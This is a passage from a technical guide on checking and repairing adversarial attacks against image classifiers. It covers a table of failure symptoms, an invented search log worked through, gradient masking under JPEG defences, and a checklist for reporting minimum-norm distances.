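6. If the attack still fails without an explanation, remove the distance limit on a few images. Failure without a limit shows that the solver is stuck.

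The third check turned up the same programming error in the PGD versions in Foolbox, CleverHans, ART and TorchAttacks, which all returned the last image instead of the best one.

These checks were designed for fixed-budget attacks, which have no weight c. The table extends them to a minimum-norm search with the margin loss.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| The loss gradient is zero at the original image | saturated softmax, or a step in the model without a useful derivative | compute the loss from logits; replace the faulty derivative with an approximation |
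| Tiny changes to the image make the loss jump | random or very noisy model | average the gradient over many noisy copies |
| The attack succeeds only at the largest c | range of c too low for the scale of the logits | extend the range, then bisect |
| Distances keep falling with more steps or restarts | unfinished optimisation, or many local minima | continue until distances settle, then try another solver |
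| Rounding changes the label back | image too close to the decision boundary | repair individual pixels or set κ slightly above 0, then measure again |
| The margin stays at the same positive value as c rises | local minimum, alternating rivals, or pixels stuck at 0 or 1 | change the starting point, the loss or the handling of the box |
| A simpler attack or a transferred example succeeds where the search fails | misleading gradients, or an attack that ignores part of the defence | attack the complete defence, with substitute gradients if necessary |

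A zero gradient is a fault only if the target class does not yet have the largest logit. It is best to measure the gradient of the loss term on its own, because the distance term can hide a zero gradient later in the run.

If the attack succeeds on an image only at the largest c, the search has no steps left to reduce c, so the distance found may be larger than necessary. This also suggests that the attack failed on other images because they needed a larger c. Listing the successful c for each image shows the problem, because many values will be at the upper end of the range.

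The distance must stop falling before it can be trusted, but it can level off above the minimum. On ImageNet, the Carlini-Wagner distances had stopped falling but were still far above those ALMA found. Running a second solver is therefore a better check than running the first for many more steps.

The last symptom is a sign of gradient masking, and how to fix the attack depends on the defence. One of the seven defences compressed images as JPEG files before classification. Adversarial examples made against the model without the compression step, then transferred to the defended model, left 74% robust accuracy. An attack that included an approximation of the compression step reduced it to 1%.

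A targeted minimum-norm search is also easier to diagnose because it has no distance limit. A solution exists whenever the model assigns any valid image to the target class, and an ordinary test image of that class is usually one. If the search finds no solution on such a model, the fault lies in the search. If it returns a distance greater than the distance to that test image, the result is too large.

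A failed check also does not prove that the reported robustness is wrong. Pintor and colleagues tested six published robust models and found that attacks without a distance limit failed on two to ten of ten images, depending on the model. They call these evaluations unreliable. This shows that the solver can get stuck, but not how many adversarial examples it missed within the usual limit of 8/255.

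Passing every check doesn't prove that the distance is close to the minimum. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2018) illustrates this with a small network and an image of the digit eight. PGD with 200 steps and ten restarts found no misclassification within an L∞ distance of 0.1, yet the paper describes the network as only seemingly robust.

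### Diagnosing a failed search from its log

The following log is invented. It describes a targeted L2 search on one image, with the squared distance, κ = 0 and an initial margin of 6.

| c | Final margin | L2 distance | Target label reached? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 5.8 | 0.01 | no |
| 0.01 | 4.0 | 0.10 | no |
| 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.25 | no |
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.25 | no |
| 10 | 1.0 | 0.25 | no |
| 100 | 1.0 | 0.25 | no |

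The image moves even at the smallest c, so the gradient isn't zero. In the first two rows, the margin falls by 20 per unit of distance. At that rate it would reach zero at a distance of 0.30, and the earlier formula 2d/g gives a threshold of c = 2 × 0.30 / 20 = 0.03. So c = 0.1 should have been enough.

Instead, the margin stops at 1.0. Increasing c from 0.1 to 100 doesn't change it, so the distance term isn't the obstacle and a larger c wouldn't help. The next step is to look at the last iterations of a run. If two rival classes alternate in having the highest logit, a loss that lowers both logits may help. If many pixels are stuck at 0 or 1, projection may work better than the tanh variables.

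If neither is the case and four random restarts also end at a margin of 1.0, the search is probably in a local minimum that attracts most nearby starting points. The search can instead start far away, from an image that the model already assigns to the target class. The margin loss is zero there, so the distance term moves the image towards the original until it meets the decision boundary. If this search ends at a distance of 0.40 and the model still assigns the image to the target class, 0.40 is a valid upper bound on the minimum distance.

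The 0.25 in the log is invalid because the model doesn't give the image the target label. A program that averages final distances without checking labels would include it and make the model look less robust than it is. Leaving the image out can also bias the mean, as in the earlier comparison of losses.

### What to report with a distance

A reader needs the following information to interpret a published distance or repeat the search:

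- the model, the number of test images, and whether images it already misclassifies count as zero;
- the norm and the pixel scale, and whether the figure is a plain distance, a squared distance or an average per pixel;
- whether the target was random, the easiest or the hardest, and how many classes the attack tried;
- the loss, and whether the program computed it from logits or from softmax probabilities;
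- the value of κ, together with the typical logit lead on unaltered images if κ is above 0;
- the smallest and largest c, the number of values tried, and how many images succeeded only at the largest;
- the solver, its learning rate and the number of steps for each c;
- the number of restarts and how the program chose the starting points;
- whether the labels and distances refer to images rounded to real pixel values;
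- the success rate, and whether the mean leaves out failed searches or assigns them a distance.
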